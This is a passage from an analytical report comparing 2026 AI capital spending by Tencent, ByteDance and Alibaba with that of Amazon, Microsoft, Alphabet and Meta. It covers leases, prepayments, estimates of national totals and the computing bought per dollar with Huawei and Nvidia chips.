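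Chip supply could make the forecast wrong, as it did the guidance for 2025. Lau acknowledged that the latest restrictions had reduced the advanced computing Tencent could rent or build abroad and might delay its next model. Mitchell was less worried about the cloud business, saying that Chinese chips could already run efficient models well and that Tencent was steadily adding more of them. Tencent may therefore be able to spend at the planned rate but still have less training capacity than it wants.

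### What Tencent wants the capacity for

Tencent lists its own products ahead of its cloud customers when it explains the spending. It is training new versions of its Hunyuan models, now called Hy, and needs servers to run WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work. In the week before the November call, WorkBuddy brought in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, over twice that of Tencent's video-conferencing service. WorkBuddy has grown quickly for a new product, but a full year at that rate would bring in about 3.4 billion yuan, or 4% of one quarter's capex.

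Tencent is testing an assistant called Xiaowei inside WeChat and hopes to offer it to all of the app's more than 1.4 billion monthly users, which could require far more computing. Xiaowei already has 30 million daily users. It runs on a small specialised model, and Tencent estimates that serving all of WeChat's users would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao, its separate chatbot, did earlier in 2026. The estimate may prove too low if people start giving Xiaowei longer and more complicated tasks.

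The advertising business uses AI to choose which advertisements people see and when. Its revenue grew 19% in the third quarter, but higher AI running costs helped reduce its profit margin.

Tencent's cloud revenue grew by 35% in the same quarter. Its founder, Pony Ma, said that the cloud business had become more profitable, partly because Tencent had assigned more of its computing capacity to renting out GPUs and selling access to models. In 2025, by contrast, Tencent had too few chips to expand the business much in mainland China. Like Alibaba, Tencent doesn't say how much of its capacity goes to customers.

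### Is ByteDance still the largest spender?

ByteDance was almost certainly China's largest spender in 2025. It budgeted about 150 billion yuan, while Alibaba spent 120 billion in the four quarters to September and Tencent spent 60 billion in nine months. The ranking for 2026 is much less clear.

| Company | January–September 2026 (billion yuan) | Whole of 2026 (billion yuan) | Basis for the whole year |
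| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | 166 | About 230–250 | Fourth quarter between 65 and 81 billion |
| ByteDance | Not published | Over 200, possibly 400–500 | Leaked plans |
| Alibaba | About 146 | About 195–215 | Fourth quarter between 50 and 68 billion |

Tencent will very probably spend more than 200 billion yuan in 2026, the minimum that ByteDance's sources gave in May. It needs only 34 billion in the last quarter to reach that total, and it spent more than that in each of the previous two quarters. ByteDance will rank first if it spends about 250 billion yuan or more, which is quite possible for a company that was discussing 400 to 500 billion. But there is only weak evidence that its spending has gone that far beyond its May plan. On the best-supported figures, Tencent is now the largest spender, followed by ByteDance, with Alibaba close behind. Baidu, the search company that was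 once China's third internet giant, is not among the leaders, because its entire 2024 revenue of about 133 billion yuan was less than Tencent's capex for the first nine months of 2026.

ByteDance could regain a clear lead in 2027. Bloomberg's sources said it might spend $100 billion that year, or about 680 billion yuan, while Mitchell's and Citi's forecasts put Tencent and Alibaba's combined spending at about 520 billion yuan. However, Bloomberg's sources gave their figure, which was conditional, six months before the new American chip rule.

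## How much are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spending?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026. They spent just over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025. Some of this spending, mostly at Amazon, has little to do with AI.

### Forecasts and spending so far

Fitzgerald, who tracks the four companies' capex every quarter, has compiled their forecasts for 2026 at three points in the year.

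| Company | Forecast at start of 2026 ($ billion) | Forecast in July ($ billion) | Forecast in October ($ billion) | Third-quarter capex ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | Over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | 210.2 |

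The third-quarter figures agree with what the companies reported. Alphabet and Microsoft announced theirs on their earnings calls. Meta's can be checked from the cash flow results in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Its operations brought in $32.8 billion, and its capital spending was $2.1 billion more than that, or $34.9 billion.

Amazon's $78.7 billion includes finance leases. Its cash capex for the quarter was $75.9 billion, according to Wallstreetcn, and its forecast for the year is also a cash figure. Amazon (2026) reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the 12 months to September. Its net spending on property and equipment was therefore $210.7 billion, up from $115.9 billion in the previous 12 months, which makes a total of $220 billion for the calendar year plausible.

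The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter. That is close to the third-quarter total, but the forecast changes vary widely by company. To meet their forecasts, Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion, at least 23% more than in the third quarter, and Meta $49 billion to $59 billion, at least 41% more. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion.

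Amazon's forecast implies that its spending will fall steeply, from $78.7 billion to about $43 billion in the fourth quarter. Subtracting the other three companies' spending from the $515 billion leaves roughly $177 billion for Amazon in the first nine months, and the $43 billion is what remains of its forecast. The calculation is rough, partly because it mixes cash spending with leases, but the drop is too large for that to explain. Either an unusual amount of equipment arrived in the summer, or Amazon will exceed its forecast.

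### Why the forecasts rose

Measured at the midpoint of each range, the total rose by about $85 billion, or 13%, between the start of the year and October. Microsoft accounts for about $30 billion of the increase, which is the least certain part because its starting figure is Fitzgerald's estimate. The other three companies raised their own forecasts by a combined $55 billion, or 11%.

The companies point to customer demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,200 a day, and that customers were "gobbling it up". Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

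The companies also have large backlogs of signed orders that they have not yet delivered. Alphabet's cloud backlog was over $500 billion when it raised its capex forecast in July, according to 财联社's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价？* (2026). Amazon's cloud backlog reached $578 billion in the autumn.

The value of a backlog depends on whether customers can pay, and a few AI developers account for much of the growth in backlogs. Microsoft reported in July that its backlog had grown by 84% in a year, to $678 billion. Excluding OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, it had grown by 25%. If OpenAI could not pay for all the computing it has ordered, Microsoft would have much less reason to build so fast.

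Higher prices also pushed the forecasts up. In April, Microsoft forecast capex of $190 billion for 2026 and attributed $25 billion of it (13%) to more expensive components, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company. If higher prices made up the same share of the other three companies' budgets, they would account for about $74 billion, more than the $55 billion those companies added to their forecasts.

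This means that the three companies may get much less than 11% more computing from an 11% increase in forecast spending. They may still be buying more equipment than they first planned, because their original forecasts probably allowed for some of the price rises.

### Why Microsoft's forecast fell

Microsoft is the only one of the four that lowered its spending forecast during the year, and it did so twice. It first cut the forecast in July, from about $190 billion to $175 billion, only because it now assumes its buildings will last longer (Quartz, 2026).

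In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending forecast a second time, to $170 billion, because some GPU capacity will arrive late. Microsoft rents some of its GPUs from other companies, including specialist AI cloud providers. Some of the capacity it expected in 2026 will now arrive in the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026).

Microsoft's capex can include rented GPUs because the company treats some rental contracts as finance leases. Hood explained in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that the company adds the full value of a finance lease to capex on the day the lease begins. A delivery delay of a few months can therefore move the whole amount into the next year.

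The delays also held down Microsoft's third-quarter capex, which was below analysts' forecasts. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites reports by Bloomberg and CNBC that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies. IREN, one such company, has postponed its target of more than $4 billion in annual revenue until 2027.

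Microsoft's forecast is $20 billion lower than in April, but this doesn't indicate that the company wants less computing. An accounting change caused $15 billion of the drop, and late deliveries caused the other $5 billion.

### What the companies want the capacity for

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent much of their capacity to cloud customers, while Meta uses its capacity mainly for its own apps and models.

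Most of Amazon's capex goes to AWS, its cloud business, whose revenue grew by 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter. AWS signed new agreements with OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta, among others. Through its Bedrock service, businesses use AI models from many developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. They pay for each request, and Amazon supplies the computing. The number of tokens Bedrock handles grew almost 17-fold in a year.

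Microsoft moves its computing capacity between several uses, depending on which is most valuable at the time. Azure, its cloud business, grew by 48% in the third quarter. Revenue from Foundry, an Azure service for building products on AI models, more than tripled. Microsoft also needs capacity for Copilot, the assistant in its office software, and for research on its own models.

Developers of the most advanced AI models accounted for a little over 10% of Microsoft's $214 billion cloud revenue in the financial year to June 2026, or more than $21 billion. That is a smaller share than Microsoft's backlog might suggest, but it could grow as Microsoft delivers the capacity that OpenAI has ordered.

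Microsoft is less ambitious with its own models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company aims to match the leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. If it does, it can leave more of its capacity for customers than a company trying to build the best model.

Alphabet has the widest range of uses for its AI spending. It trains and runs its Gemini models, uses AI in search and YouTube, and rents computing power to Google Cloud customers. Cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Search brought in $63.4 billion but grew only 12%. Alphabet has also begun selling systems built on its TPU chips to other companies. It counts equipment awaiting sale as inventory, so its capex excludes some of the AI hardware it pays for.

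Meta pays for its investment with advertising revenue. In the third quarter, it showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Like ByteDance, Meta uses AI to choose what people see and which advertisements to show them. Better AI may have contributed to both increases, but Meta's results do not separate the effect of AI from that of stronger advertiser demand.

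Meta also wants to compete with the leading AI developers. In the third quarter, it launched an AI agent called Muse, along with Muse Wonder, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described as the company's first frontier model (Meta, 2026). Muse needs a lot of computing to run. Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, but total computing could still grow if many more people use Muse.

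Meta rents some computing from AWS under an agreement, as well as building its own. Amazon's capex includes the servers Meta rents, so Meta has access to more computing than its own capex pays for.

### Spending that is not for AI

Amazon has by far the most spending outside AI. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of its third-quarter capex, or 65%. The other $27.6 billion covers the rest of the company, including its warehouses and delivery network. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that Amazon's forecast of $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. Some of the semiconductors are for AI, but the satellites are for an internet service.

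Without the $27.6 billion, the four companies' capex for the quarter comes to about $183 billion. Some of that is not for AI either, because cloud companies also rent out ordinary servers for websites, databases and file storage. Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its third-quarter capex on short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs, but did not say how much went on each. Even a precise split would not show how much was for AI, since AI agents do much of their work on CPUs.

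AI's share of the growth in capital spending is clearer than its share of the total. Amazon's yearly spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in the 12 months to September, and the company says the increase was primarily for AI. Its capex was $128 billion in 2025, so the planned $220 billion would be an increase of 72%. Amazon's retail sales are growing far too slowly for new warehouses to explain an increase that large.

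### What the companies say about 2027

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" on capex in 2027 than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly", but neither has given a figure. Jassy expects AWS revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

Microsoft expects its capex to grow faster in the first half of 2027, when the delayed GPU capacity should arrive. Some of that increase will be spending postponed from 2026. According to 杨's summary, Meta's October outlook includes a 2027 forecast for losses at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, but not for capex.

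Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a total of $1 trillion in 2027, unless something slows the AI industry down. That would be 37% more than the midpoint of the companies' 2026 forecast, and an average of $250 billion a quarter. They already spent $210 billion in the third quarter, so they could reach $1 trillion with much slower growth than in the past year. This is one analyst's estimate, and late deliveries can hold spending down even when a company has the money and the customers, as happened to Microsoft in October.

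### ByteDance's budget in days of US spending

The four US companies together spent $210.2 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.28 billion a day. ByteDance's original budget for all of 2026 was 160 billion yuan ($22.7 billion), about as much as the four companies spent every ten days.

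## How large is the gap once the figures are put on the same basis?

ByteDance's May 2026 plan of 200 billion yuan is about 4% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect to spend combined in 2026, or roughly 6% after correcting for accounting differences. The percentage depends more on which of the two leaked May figures is used than on those corrections. Together, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba will probably spend 13–20% as much as the four US companies.

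### The uncorrected ratios

| ByteDance's 2026 budget | The four US companies' forecast for 2026 | ByteDance's budget as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $23 billion (December 2025 plan) | Over $640 billion (start of 2026) | 3.6% |
| $30 billion (early May 2026) | $720–740 billion (October 2026) | 4.1% |
| $70 billion (late May 2026, upper limit) | $720–740 billion (October 2026) | 9.6% |

These ratios compare ByteDance with four US companies combined. The four expect to spend an average of about $183 billion, so ByteDance's budget is a sixth of the average at $30 billion and well over a third at $70 billion. Meta is the closest match because it also runs social apps. ByteDance's budget is 21% of Meta's forecast on the lower figure and 50% on the higher one.

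Adding Tencent and Alibaba gives a fairer comparison of the two countries' largest companies. Tencent will probably spend 230–250 billion yuan in 2026 and Alibaba 195–215 billion. If ByteDance spends 200 billion yuan, the three companies would together spend $94–100 billion, or about 13% of the US total. If ByteDance spends 400–500 billion yuan, the combined total would be $124–145 billion, or 17–20% of the US total.

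### Exchange rates and financial years

The Financial Times converted 160 billion yuan to $23 billion, which implies a rate of 6.96 yuan to the dollar. At 6.70, the same budget is worth nearly $24 billion. By 1 December 2026 the yuan was slightly stronger still, at 6.65 to the dollar, based on the conversion of $1 trillion to 6.65 trillion yuan in *穆迪警告：美国六大AI企业2027年支出将突破1万亿美元，风险正流向贷款机构* (宋, 2026). At that rate, ByteDance's original plan rises from 3.6% to 3.8% of the US companies' first forecasts, although the budget in yuan is the same.

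Part of that increase is real, because suppliers price imported chips in dollars and a stronger yuan therefore buys more of them. It doesn't change how many Chinese chips a company can afford.

The ByteDance plan and the four US forecasts all cover calendar 2026, so differences in financial years don't affect ByteDance's ratio. Alibaba's financial year, however, ends in March, so the 126 billion yuan that BOFIT gives for its latest financial year covers only three months of 2026. Using it as the 2026 figure would understate Alibaba's likely spending by 35–41%. Microsoft's annual report has a similar problem because its year ends in June. Spending is growing so fast that a total six or nine months out of date is too low.

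### Leases, warehouses and rented buildings

Microsoft counts finance leases in its capex, and it is unclear whether ByteDance does. These leases made up 13.7% of Microsoft's capex in the June 2026 quarter. If they make up the same percentage of its $170 billion forecast, removing them would lower the US total by about $23 billion and raise ByteDance's share from 4.1% to 4.2%.

Excluding Amazon's warehouses and satellites makes a bigger difference. In the third quarter, 35% of Amazon's capex was outside AWS. At that rate, about $77 billion of its $220 billion forecast has little to do with AI, and excluding that amount makes ByteDance's share 4.6%. This correction is more appropriate for the $30 billion figure, which seems to cover only AI, than for the $70 billion figure, which may include ordinary offices and servers.

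Tencent's figures need some trimming for the same reason. Its capex also covers land-use rights, office campuses and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026).

The largest correction in ByteDance's favour is for rented buildings. ByteDance rents nearly all its space in China, so its landlords record most of the cost of buildings, power supply and cooling. An American company that builds its own data centres counts those costs as capex. Bank of Italy economists estimate that server racks account for 67% of the cost of an American data centre. If ByteDance spent its whole $30 billion on racks, the complete data centres would cost about $45 billion, or 6.2% of the US forecast. That is an upper limit, since ByteDance builds some sites itself and Chinese buildings are cheaper.

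US companies rent buildings too, and many of those leases never reach their capex. 张, in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元*, reports estimates by the investment bank Morgan Stanley of the value of the leases that each company will add in 2027:

| Company | New leases in 2027 ($ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | 57.2 |
| Microsoft | 45.3 |
| Meta | 37.2 |
| Amazon | 28.4 |
| Alphabet | 26.6 |

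Without Oracle, a software and cloud company, the total is $137.5 billion, which would add about 14% to the $1 trillion of capex that the four may spend in 2027. The true addition is probably smaller, because Morgan Stanley assumes that company forecasts exclude leases, but Microsoft's forecast already includes its finance leases. If the four's 2026 capex were also 14% higher, ByteDance's share would fall to 3.6%.

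| Correction, made on its own | ByteDance's share, starting from 4.1% |
| --- | --- |
| Remove Microsoft's finance leases | 4.2% |
| Remove Amazon's spending outside AWS | 4.6% |
| Add the buildings ByteDance rents | Up to 6.2% |
| Add US leases that capex excludes | About 3.6% |

The fairest comparison counts rented buildings on both sides and leaves out Amazon's warehouses. On that basis, ByteDance's $45 billion is about 6% of a US total of roughly $755 billion. The same method would give about 14% for the $70 billion plan, but that is probably too high because a total capital budget of that size is more likely to include buildings already.

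ByteDance also uses computing that is counted in other companies' capex. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-centre capacity that large Chinese technology companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. Their figure excludes hundreds of thousands of GPUs that these companies rent from Western clouds. Some of the US spending in this comparison therefore pays for computing that Chinese companies use. Bank of Italy economists put the cost of a rack of 72 GPUs at $4.5 million, which implies about $6 billion of investment for every 100,000 GPUs, though many of the rented chips are probably older and cheaper than those in the estimate.

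### What Tencent's capex leaves out

Tencent's accounts for July to September 2026 show how much computing a company can pay for outside its capex.

| Measure | Billion yuan | $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capex recorded | 81.4 | 12.2 |
| Cash paid for capex | 65.1 | 9.8 |
| Compute prepayments | About 86 | About 12.9 |

Tencent recorded 16 billion yuan more capex than it paid for, mainly because of timing. A year earlier, its managers said that server suppliers typically allow 60 days for payment, according to iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*. In the quarter they were discussing, Tencent paid 20 billion yuan but recorded only 13 billion of capex, because it was still paying for equipment from earlier months. Such differences largely cancel out over several years.

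The prepayments are a separate outlay. 郑 (2026), in *资本开支814亿、同比增527%*, reports that Tencent's operations brought in only 2.6 billion yuan of cash in the quarter. Subtracting 65.1 billion for capex, 4.6 billion for media content and 2 billion for leases leaves free cash flow of minus 69.1 billion. Tencent said that without its prepayments for computing, free cash flow would have been 16.9 billion. 凤凰网's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) calculates the prepayments as the difference between those two figures, 86 billion yuan.

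Tencent deducted the prepayments before arriving at the 2.6 billion, so the 65.1 billion it paid for capex does not include them. However, they serve much the same purpose as capex. 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026) lists their uses as improving the Hy models, running the WorkBuddy agent, adding AI to other products and serving cloud customers.

Tencent's capex payments and prepayments total 151 billion yuan ($22.7 billion), 86% more than its recorded capex. Its recorded capex was 35% of Meta's capex in the same quarter, while the total including prepayments was 65%.

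The wider measure overstates Tencent's quarterly spending, because a prepayment can cover several years of computing. If the 86 billion yuan covered three years, only about 7 billion would belong to each quarter. Some of it could also appear in capex later, if Tencent has paid in advance for servers that it will own. Most of it is probably for rented computing, since Tencent reported it under operations and companies normally report payments for their own equipment under investment.

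Tencent's second-quarter operating cash flow also included about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, according to *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group. Over the two quarters, Tencent prepaid about 137 billion yuan and recorded 134 billion of capex. A comparison based on capex alone therefore misses about half of what Tencent put into computing and other long-lived assets during those six months.

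If ByteDance makes similar prepayments, its capital budget understates its spending too. It publishes no cash-flow statement, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation.

### What the US companies have promised to pay

The largest sums missing from US capex are far bigger than the 86 billion yuan Tencent has already paid, but they are commitments to pay later. In August 2026, the credit-rating agency Moody's put six US companies' data-centre leases at about $1.2 trillion, according to Caixin Global. Over $820 billion of that was for leases that had not yet begun.

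In a wider count in September, Moody's found about $2.8 trillion of AI-related commitments outside the balance sheets of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, up from $350 billion in 2023 (杨, *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*).

| Commitment | A year earlier ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leases on data centres not yet built | 662 | Over 1,000 |
| Purchase commitments | 528 | 1,570 |
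| Guarantees | 51 | 137 |

Besides its $924 billion of purchase commitments, Alphabet had $152 billion of not-yet-started leases and other obligations at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald.

These sums can't simply be added to a year's capex. If the $1.2 trillion of leases ran for an average of 15 years, the rent would be about $80 billion a year, or a tenth of the same six companies' 2026 capex. Alphabet's purchase commitments include energy, which is a running cost, and inventory, some of it for the AI systems it sells to other companies. Much of the rest will become capex when the equipment arrives. Moody's also notes that the companies will not pay all of the $2.8 trillion.

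The commitments matter more for later years, because US companies have already contracted for enough equipment and buildings to keep their spending high well beyond 2026, unless they cancel or renegotiate. Tencent's prepayments make its 2026 spending look closer to the US level, but they equal only 1.4% of Alphabet's purchase commitments.

### National totals and the companies behind them

Several organisations have compared total Chinese and US spending. Their estimates of China's share range from a tenth to a fifth, partly because they count different companies.

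The lowest estimate comes from the Swiss bank UBS, which expected leading Chinese internet companies to spend about 400 billion yuan ($56.6 billion) in 2025, a tenth as much as their US peers (Liu, 2025, *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*). Liu does not name the companies, but UBS's total almost certainly includes ByteDance. Alibaba and Tencent together spent only around 200 billion yuan that year, and the smaller internet companies could hardly have made up the rest without ByteDance's 150 billion.

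The estimate that Chinese spending is a tenth of US spending is probably a little low. It implies US spending of $566 billion, whereas Morgan Stanley's figures imply about $490 billion for 2025, even with leases and the smaller AI cloud companies included. Chinese spending was 12% of that total.

Other estimates for 2025 covered more of China's economy. Researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected companies to invest 490 billion yuan in AI, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Their sample included ByteDance and the three big telecoms operators. Bank of America estimated 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) for all of China. The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* puts this at a fifth of the yearly US spending that the consultancy Bain expected. Estimates from two banks therefore put China's spending at a tenth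 and a fifth of the US level in the same year.

Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI capex to double in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). It puts US data-centre investment at around $800 billion and China's build-out at 15–20% of the US level. It says the 932 billion comes from a survey of 13 listed companies:

- Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom
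- the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax
- the data-centre operators GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

The list leaves out ByteDance but includes Huawei, although Huawei has no listed shares. Yet Rhodium also names ByteDance's larger budget as the biggest contributor to the year's growth, which makes sense only if the total includes ByteDance. The most likely explanation is that Rhodium used different groups of companies for its spending forecast and its study of financing.

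China's share is 17% if the total already includes ByteDance. If it doesn't, adding $30 billion for ByteDance would raise the share to 21%, and adding $70 billion would raise it to 26%.

Moody's arrived at nearly the same total as Rhodium. *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* (Moody's, 2026), published on 27 August, compares leading technology companies in the two countries. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* gives the Chinese figures as $65 billion in 2025, about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027. Moody's expected the six US companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, which puts Chinese spending at about 18% of the US figure.

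Moody's $140 billion total for Chinese companies seems to include about $70 billion for ByteDance, which is the most that ByteDance might spend according to a Bloomberg report Moody's cites. Tencent and Alibaba together will probably spend $64–70 billion in 2026, and Baidu would spend about $7 billion if it kept up its June-quarter pace of 11.4 billion yuan. That leaves $63–69 billion for everyone else, and ByteDance is the only other Chinese internet company known to have discussed a budget that large. If ByteDance were counted at $30 billion instead, the Chinese total would be just over $100 billion, and the share would fall to 13–14%.

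| Estimate | Year | China | China as a share of the US | Is ByteDance included? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UBS | 2025 | $57 billion | About 10% | Almost certainly |
| Bank of America | 2025 | $98 billion | About 20% | Probably, as it covers all of China |
| Rhodium Group | 2026 | $139 billion | 15–20% | Probably, but its list omits ByteDance |
| Moody's | 2026 | $140 billion | About 18% | Very probably, at close to $70 billion |

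The table does not show a trend over time. The share Bank of America estimates for 2025 is higher than the one Moody's estimates for 2026, although Chinese spending roughly doubled in between. The two estimates for 2026 may both depend on the same Bloomberg report about ByteDance, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were known to be independent.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In late 2025, Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to invest just over $70 billion in AI in 2026, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Less than a year later, Moody's total was twice as high.

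### How the ratio can narrow while the dollar gap widens

A company that spends less than a rival can raise its spending by a larger percentage and still fall further behind in dollars. Alibaba's and Tencent's published accounts show this, so the point doesn't depend on leaked figures.

| July–September | Alibaba and Tencent | Four US companies | Ratio | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $6.3 billion | $114 billion | 5.5% | $108 billion |
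| 2026 | $19.8 billion | $210 billion | 9.4% | $190 billion |

The two Chinese companies tripled their spending while the US companies increased theirs by 84%, so Chinese spending as a percentage of US spending rose by almost four points. The dollar gap still widened by $82 billion, because the US companies added $96 billion and the Chinese companies added less than $14 billion.

Tencent's chip shortage in 2025 exaggerates the change in the ratio. If Tencent had spent at its average for the first half of that year, the earlier ratio would have been nearly 7%. The improvement was also uneven, as the ratio was over 10% in April to June 2026 and then fell in the following quarter.

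The dollar gap is forecast to grow in 2027, but forecasts differ on whether the ratio of Chinese to US spending will rise or fall. Rhodium expects Chinese spending to rise by 39%, to $193 billion. By December, Moody's expected the six US companies to spend $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). If US spending is $1 trillion, Rhodium's forecast would raise the ratio from 17% to 19% and widen the gap from $661 billion to about $807 billion. With Moody's lower forecast for China, the ratio would fall to between 16% and 17%, and the gap would reach about $835 billion.

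To stop the gap from growing in 2027, Chinese companies would have to match a US increase of $200 billion, which would require 144% growth from $139 billion. If Chinese spending grew by 39% a year and US spending by 25%, the gap in dollars would keep widening for more than a decade, even though the ratio of US to Chinese spending would fall each year.

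## How much computing does the money buy in each country?

A dollar buys less AI computing in China than in the US. At September 2026 prices, a dollar spent on Huawei's newest chips buys between a sixth and two-thirds as much computing as a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300, depending on the chip and the type of calculation. China's cheaper buildings and electricity do not make up the difference, because Chinese chips need more of both to do the same work.

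### The formula

The computing a company gets from its budget depends on four other quantities:

compute bought = (budget × share spent on chips ÷ price per chip) × performance per chip × share of time in use

The part in brackets is the number of chips. Multiplying it by performance gives the most computing those chips could do, and the last term reduces this to what they actually do.

The share spent on chips probably differs least between China and the United States. In December 2025, ByteDance planned to spend 53% of its budget on AI processors. Computing hardware makes up an estimated 58–68% of the cost of American data centres, but that includes the rest of the server as well as the chips. Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50–75% of their capital budgets on foreign chips alone, according to Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers*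 (2025).

### Chip prices and performance

Huawei sells its newest chip, the Ascend 950, in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory and suits the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's request. The 950DT has faster memory, which helps with training and with generating the answer. Huawei still sells its older chip, the 910C.

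The table compares them with two Nvidia chips. Speed is in H100 equivalents at 8-bit precision, meaning the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. The 910C does not support 8-bit calculations, so its figure uses 16-bit speeds.

| Chip | Price | Speed (H100 = 1) | Price per H100 equivalent | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | About 2.5 | $16,000 | 8 |
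| Nvidia H200 | $20,000 | 1 | $20,000 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $16,400 | About 0.8 | $21,000 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | $11,900 | 0.5 | $24,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | $37,300 | 0.5 | $74,000 | 4 |

Epoch AI estimated the B300 price, and the H200 price is what ByteDance expected to pay in December 2025. The Huawei prices are minimums that unnamed sources gave in September 2026. 华尔街见闻's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* reports that the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to over 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to over 110,000.

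The 950DT's price is the least certain because Huawei had not yet launched the chip. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) puts it above 250,000 yuan, 20–50% more than Huawei had quoted two months earlier. Epoch AI assumed only about $20,000 and noted that no authoritative price existed.

That assumption makes a large difference. At 4-bit precision, which many companies use for inference, the B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion calculations a second and the Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion. Epoch AI found that the B300 gave 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as a 950DT priced at $20,000. At the 950DT's higher price, the B300 gives 6.3 times as much. It gives about twice as much per dollar as the cheaper 950PR.

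Chinese chips compare better on memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can feed data to the processor. Generating an answer requires reading the model's stored parameters repeatedly, so bandwidth often limits speed more than the processor does. The 950DT would match the B300's bandwidth per dollar at a price of $20,000, but it offers about half as much at $37,300.

Other Chinese chips are harder to place in the table. The 690, a chip from the Beijing designer Cambricon, is about 70% as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, according to a brokerage report cited by 华尔街见闻. Its price has reportedly risen by 20–30%, but no source gives the price itself, and Cambricon says it has not announced an increase. Alibaba pays to design and make the chips it uses from its subsidiary T-Head, and no outside designer takes a profit, so a market price would be a poor guide to Alibaba's cost.

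### Why memory costs more in China

The 950DT and 950PR have the same processor and differ mainly in their memory, but the 950DT costs at least 170,000 yuan (about $25,000) more. US export controls restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy it on grey markets at several times the international price, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026).

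Even so, the cost of memory probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In its estimates of smuggling, Epoch AI uses a deliberately low price of $15 per gigabyte. The 950DT's 144 gigabytes would cost about $2,200 at that price, and less than $25,000 even at ten times that price. Huawei may be charging more because the chip is scarce, or the card may include other expensive components.

### How much of the time chips are in use

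A chip does no work while it waits for data, users or repairs. ChinaTalk assumes that data-centre chips are busy 80% of the time in training and 40% in inference, and uses an average of 60% for both countries.

The true figure is probably lower for Chinese chips because the software for running AI models on them, such as Huawei's CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek then went back to using Nvidia chips.

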